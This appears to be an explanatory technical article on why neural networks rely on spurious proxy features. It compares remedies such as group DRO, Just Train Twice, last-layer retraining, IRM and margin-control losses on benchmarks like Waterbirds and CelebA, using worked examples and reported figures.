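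OLMo 3 provides a better comparison, because its versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights trained on the same data. In the tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, the larger version was better at inference, scoring 61.6% on intact ANLI pairs against 51.4% for the smaller one, and 98.0% against 94.6% on the new cue-free pairs. But the two versions were about equally able to exploit cues. With nouns removed, the larger version's R was 18 points higher on MNLI-style pairs than on cue-free ones, and the smaller version's was 19 points higher.

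Experiments that deliberately add a proxy to the training data are less encouraging, though they cover only small models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports on fine-tuned language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. Stronger spurious correlations made the models worse at recalling facts about people in their training data, and less likely to indicate that they had no information about people who weren't in it. Increasing model size within this range didn't reduce the harm.

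Large vision-language models still rely on proxy features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on questions about real-world images and found that even the best at the time often used spurious cues.

A larger data set can also contain a stronger proxy. Stojnić and colleagues found a stronger link between compression and category in ImageNet-21k than in the standard ImageNet collection (0.067 versus 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), although ImageNet-21k has roughly ten times as many photographs. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about how a picture had been processed, and compression and resizing affected their answers more. The networks' training recipes differed slightly, so the data may not be the only cause, but the controlled compression experiment also suggests that the data matter.

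## What reduces reliance on proxies, and what each remedy needs to know

When a proxy and the intended concept fit the labels equally well, no training procedure can identify the intended one from the data alone. A remedy therefore has to add something, whether pictures, a record of the proxy, or only an assumption about how networks learn. If a remedy that adds only an assumption works, that is some evidence for the assumption.

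### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Most comparisons of remedies use the same two image collections. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photos of birds on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the proxy because most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the other collection, CelebA, the network has to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrities' faces. The proxy is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

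Each combination of label and proxy value forms a group, so both tasks have four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report these figures for plain training, which minimises the average loss:

| Waterbirds group | Accuracy | CelebA group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.3% | Man, not blond | 99.3% |
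| Waterbird on water | 96.3% | Woman, not blond | 95.1% |
| Landbird on water | 73.3% | Woman, blond | 89.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.6% | Man, blond | 47.2% |

Some of the errors on blond men arise because only 15% of the training pictures show blond hair, which biases the network towards "not blond" for everyone, including women. A remedy that only balances the two labels can therefore raise worst-group accuracy without reducing the network's reliance on gender.

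### Adding counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to collect the cases that are rare or missing. Suppose the cow and camel data contain 1,000 pictures, 50 of which are counterexamples. Adding 56 more brings the background's agreement with the label just below 90%, so shape becomes the better predictor and the simple two-input network follows it. It takes 900 more to bring the agreement down to 50% and remove the background's weight entirely. (This assumes that the animal's shape is as clear in the new pictures as in the old ones.)

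Comparing two versions of Waterbirds gives a rough idea of how much counterexamples help a real network. In the 2025 paper *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, plain training reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% when 95% of the birds matched their background and 46.4% when all of them did. So a small share of counterexamples added about 18 points, although the 46.4% figure varied a lot between runs.

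Someone has to suspect that a model relies on the background before they know to photograph cows on beaches. New examples can also correct a model's reliance on one known proxy without correcting its reliance on others. For example, McCoy and colleagues added sentence pairs to BERT's training data that targeted the same word-overlap patterns that HANS tests.

### Giving rare groups more weight

If new pictures are too expensive, one can make the existing counterexamples count for more in training. The usual methods are to weight each group by the inverse of its size or to sample every group equally often. In the cow and camel data, either method makes the background agree with the label half the time, just as adding 900 new pictures would.

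Sagawa and colleagues use a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. One step of training works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights move.
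3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

The table shows the weights over two rounds on cows and camels. To keep the arithmetic short, the example updates all four groups at once, with η = 1. The first-round losses correspond to margins of -2, -1, 2 and 2, and the second-round losses are invented.

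| Group | Share of pictures | First loss | Weight after round 1 | Second loss | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 2.13 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 1.31 | 0.26 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.08 |

All weights start at 0.25. Cows on sand have the highest loss at first, so they quickly get more than half of the total weight. Training on them makes the network more likely to answer "cow", which helps with cows on sand but does little for camels on grass. Camels on grass then have the highest loss and get the largest weight, a shift that fixed weights can't make.

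Group DRO does little if the network can memorise its training set. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, no group stands out as the worst. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by limiting how closely the network could fit the data, either with a penalty on large weights far stronger than usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures:

| | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, plain | CelebA, group DRO |
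|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

These results support the earlier explanation that networks follow the proxy and memorise the exceptions. With standard training, plain networks got at least 99.9% of the worst group's training pictures right, but far fewer of its test pictures. Adding the strong penalty prevented memorisation, and accuracy on those training pictures fell to 35.7% in Waterbirds. With group DRO and the same penalty, accuracy was 97.5%, and most of it carried over to the test pictures.

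Small groups remain easier to memorise than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

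Sampling the groups equally provides much of the benefit. In a wider search over settings, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The difference was larger on MNLI, where the proxy was a negation word in the second sentence. Group DRO scored 77.7%, plain training 66.4% and equal sampling 64.8%, apparently because the network overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

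Both methods need a proxy label for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 gender labels. They also need the training set to contain counterexamples, because weighting a group with no examples has no effect.

### Using a first network's mistakes

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice (JTT), does not require labelling the proxy in the training data. It trains a network for a limited time and collects every training example the network gets wrong. If networks learn the proxy first, these examples should be mostly counterexamples to the proxy. JTT then trains a second network on the full data, with each of the collected examples repeated many times.

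JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across these and two text tasks, it closed an average of 75% of the gap between plain training and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%.

However, the mistakes were not mostly counterexamples. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, or 49 pictures. These made up only 19.1% of its mistakes, which implies about 257 mistakes in total. Roughly half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got these wrong because waterbirds are rare in the training set.

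When the team removed waterbirds on water from the set of mistakes, worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7%. When they swapped each mistake for a random picture from the same group, it stayed at 86%. So JTT works by changing how much each group counts, and part of its gain comes from giving more weight to a rare label. The headline result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that networks learn proxies first.

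The first network must also train long enough to learn the proxy but not so long that it memorises the exceptions. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked better than shorter or longer training. Collecting the mistakes anew every 10 passes while the second network trained reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. One likely reason is that counterexamples drop out of the set once the network gets them right, and the network can then start relying on the proxy again.

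### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using held-out data in which the groups are balanced. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this can work only if the network has learned both the intended feature and the proxy, even if its output relies mainly on the proxy.

A network might have one hidden unit that responds to shape and another that responds to background, with last-layer weights of 2.20 and 2.94. If the last layer is refitted on held-out pictures where the background predicts the label correctly only half the time, the background weight moves to zero and the shape weight stays at 2.20. The network then relies on shape, although its earlier layers are unchanged. If no unit responded to shape, refitting the last layer could not make the network rely on it.

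Success therefore shows that the earlier layers contain information about the intended feature in a form that a weighted sum can use. The network may have learned its shape detectors before training on the biased data, because researchers usually start with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

The XOR results of LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that DFR should fail when counterexamples are extremely rare, because the network then has no signal that the last layer can use. JTT's assumption would still hold, because the network's mistakes would be almost exactly the counterexamples.

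The held-out data matter because a network may have memorised the counterexamples it was trained on, and so already get them right. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the earlier layers on one part of the training data and the last layer on the other. This method compared favourably with group DRO and JTT on image and text tasks.

### Comparing environments

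*Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced the cow and camel example, proposes a method of the same name (IRM). IRM requires training data from several sources, called environments, and tries to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

Suppose the cow and camel pictures come from two farms of equal size. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures on both farms, while background agrees in 99% on the first and 91% on the second. Background is the better predictor on each farm, and a network trained in the plain way relies on it more. But the ideal score for grass is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 on the first farm and log(0.91/0.09) = 2.31 on the second, while the ideal score for a cow shape is 2.20 on both.

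The practical version of IRM adds a penalty to the loss. For each environment, it measures how fast the loss would change if all the scores were multiplied by a number slightly above 1, and squares that rate. A rule that gives grass the compromise score of 2.94 has a rate of -0.12 on the first farm, where larger scores would reduce the loss, and +0.12 on the second, where smaller scores would. A rule that gives a cow shape 2.20 has a rate of zero on both farms, so a strong penalty favours shape.

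If background agreed with the label in 95% of pictures on both farms, the grass rule would have no penalty either. IRM therefore needs environments where the proxy's strength differs. Someone has to divide the data in a way that reveals this difference, but no one has to label the proxy.

The original test, Coloured MNIST, has the same structure. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so a perfect reading of the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The network relied on the colour under plain training and mainly on the digit under IRM.

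Kamath and colleagues later showed that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant feature even in simple problems modelled on the original examples, and can then do worse than plain training. Results on real data are mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared many remedies on seven data sets. On chest X-rays, with patients' race labelled in training, IRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 41.7% for plain training and 69.6% for group DRO. On records of heart patients, with age labels available only for tuning, IRM scored 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for plain training.

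### Equalising the margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, change the loss instead of the data. Their remedy assumes that the intended feature perfectly predicts the label, as the bird does in a Waterbirds picture.

If shape always predicts the label correctly, a network that uses only shape can give every picture a margin of 3, while one that splits its weight evenly between shape and background has a margin of 3 where they agree and 0 where they conflict. Relying on the proxy therefore makes the margins unequal. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, only a rule that uses the perfect feature alone gives every training example the same positive margin.

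The ordinary logistic loss doesn't reward equal margins, since it keeps falling as any margin grows. Margin-control losses rise again beyond some point. One of them adds the penalty on the squared score that Pezeshki and colleagues had used on their crescents:

log(1 + exp(-y f(x))) + λ f(x)²

Another remedy uses the logistic loss up to a threshold u and treats a margin m above u as 2u - m. With u = 2, a margin of 5 gets a penalty of 1.31, the same as a margin of -1. The network lowers this loss by bringing all its margins close to 2.

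In an experiment with 1,000 training examples and 300 inputs, one input matched the label perfectly, and a proxy ten times as large matched the label 90% of the time. The other inputs were noise. A linear model with plain training fitted every training example, but even after 50,000 passes it scored below 40% on test data where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time. The model had used the noise to memorise the training examples where the proxy did not match the label. A margin-control loss brought test accuracy close to 100%.

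Margin control depends on the assumption that the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. In the original cow and camel data, shape is wrong in 10% of pictures and background in only 5%, so the background rule has more uniform margins and margin control would favour the proxy.

### The hidden need for proxy labels

JTT and margin control need no proxy labels in the training data, but researchers have to choose settings such as how long to train and how strong a penalty to use. They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate labelled set reserved for such choices. They can compute that accuracy only if the validation set has proxy labels.

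Average accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy on counterexamples when choosing a model. If 5% of the pictures are counterexamples, raising accuracy on them from 60% to 90% adds 1.5 points to the average. If accuracy on the other pictures falls by 2 points, the average loses 1.9, so choosing by average accuracy would reject the model that does better on counterexamples.

When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results were worse than those of plain training tuned with proxy labels. Tuning can work with few labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 pictures, though it dropped to 76.0% with a twentieth. But labelling even a small set requires someone to know what the proxy is.

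Puli and colleagues compared methods with and without proxy labels for tuning. Without them, they chose settings by average accuracy with equal weight for each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over only two runs:

| | Waterbirds, with proxy labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with proxy labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
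| JTT | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on squared score | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| Threshold loss | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Margin control depended less on the labels than JTT did, but it still lost 4 to 11 points on CelebA without them.

Another substitute is the network's accuracy on its worst class, which *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses when no group labels exist. This measure helps when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do, but it can't reveal a proxy that causes equal numbers of errors in every class.

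### What happens under fair tuning

The same method can score very differently in different papers. Plain training on CelebA scored 41.1% in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, 47.2% in the study by Liu and colleagues, and 72.8% in the one by Puli and colleagues. JTT scored 33.9 points higher than plain training in the Liu study and 2.4 points higher in the Puli study. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could shift plain training's score by more than 20 points, which is more than most gains that papers report for new methods.

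Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had raised this problem for methods meant to work on new data sources. They tuned each method in their survey by the same random search, and their results suggested that plain training might be as good as the best alternatives. Nagarajan and colleagues add that this may only mean nobody had yet found a substantial improvement, so it doesn't vindicate plain training.

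Recent comparisons have adopted stricter tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows the protocol of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and reports the highest worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA for its own method. But it chose the final version of every network by worst-group accuracy, so even the methods designed to work without proxy labels used those labels for selection. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU hours to tune each method on each data set. It questions whether earlier gains came from fair comparisons, because many studies had kept the main training settings fixed.

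Gourabathina and colleagues ran their comparison partly without any proxy labels, choosing settings by accuracy on the worst class. Two of their data sets are new here. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, where mentions of groups such as Muslims act as proxies, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI | CheXpert |
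|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.4% |
| Last layer refitted with balanced classes | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 74.6% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 75.8% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 75.3% |

MARLA is the team's own method, so its lead needs independent confirmation. It keeps the trained network fixed and adds a small correction to its output, fitted mainly to held-out examples that the network handles badly. It therefore relies on both JTT's assumption about mistakes and DFR's assumption about the earlier layers, and it can't recover a feature those layers lack.

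Refitting the last layer clearly improves on plain training for all three image collections, but has little effect on MNLI. Part of the gain comes from balancing the classes, which requires no knowledge of the proxy. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also cites evidence that balancing the classes and then training normally can improve results for the worst-performing group.

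A remedy can also do harm when worst-group accuracy is already close to the average. On the records of heart patients, plain training gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.3% and an average of 95.1%. JTT, tuned without proxy labels, reduced worst-group accuracy to 67.2%.

### When there is more than one proxy

Removing one proxy can leave a network more dependent on another. Suppose a date stamp from one photographer's camera also predicts "cow" in the cow and camel data, and agrees with the label in 93% of pictures. If the errors of the three inputs are independent, a simple network trained to convergence gives shape a weight of 2.20, background 2.94 and the stamp 2.59. Each weight is smaller than the sum of the other two, so any two inputs that agree determine the prediction. When the stamp is misleading, the network is still right whenever shape and background are both right, which happens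 85.5% of the time.

Balancing the groups by background reduces the background's weight to zero. Shape keeps its weight of 2.20 and the stamp keeps 2.59, so the stamp now determines every answer. Accuracy on pictures with a misleading stamp drops from 85.5% to zero, while accuracy on the groups labeled by background improves. In a nonlinear network, gradient starvation could make the problem worse, because once the background no longer explains the labels, the training signal grows for the next most available feature, which may be another proxy.

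Gourabathina and colleagues prove a general version of this risk for group DRO. In any population with at least two groups, there is some group whose omission from the objective allows a solution that is optimal for the remaining groups but worse than plain training on the omitted group. The only exception is when plain training was already optimal for the remaining groups. The proof doesn't show that this happens for every omitted group, or how large the harm is.

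Group DRO still helped in their experiments with incomplete labels. They labelled one identity at a time in CivilComments and measured the worst result over all identities. Plain training scored 48.0%, while group DRO scored 66.7% when the labelled identity was Black, 62.9% for LGBTQ and 63.3% for Muslim. On CheXpert, group DRO with only race labelled raised the worst result across combinations of race and gender from 41.7% to 69.6%.

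These tasks may be too easy, because class balance seems to explain much of the improvement. Refitting the last layer on balanced classes, using identity labels only for tuning, reached 61.5% to 63.1% on CivilComments and about 71% on CheXpert. A harder test would balance the classes, include two proxies of similar strength, label only one of them, and measure accuracy on counterexamples to the other.
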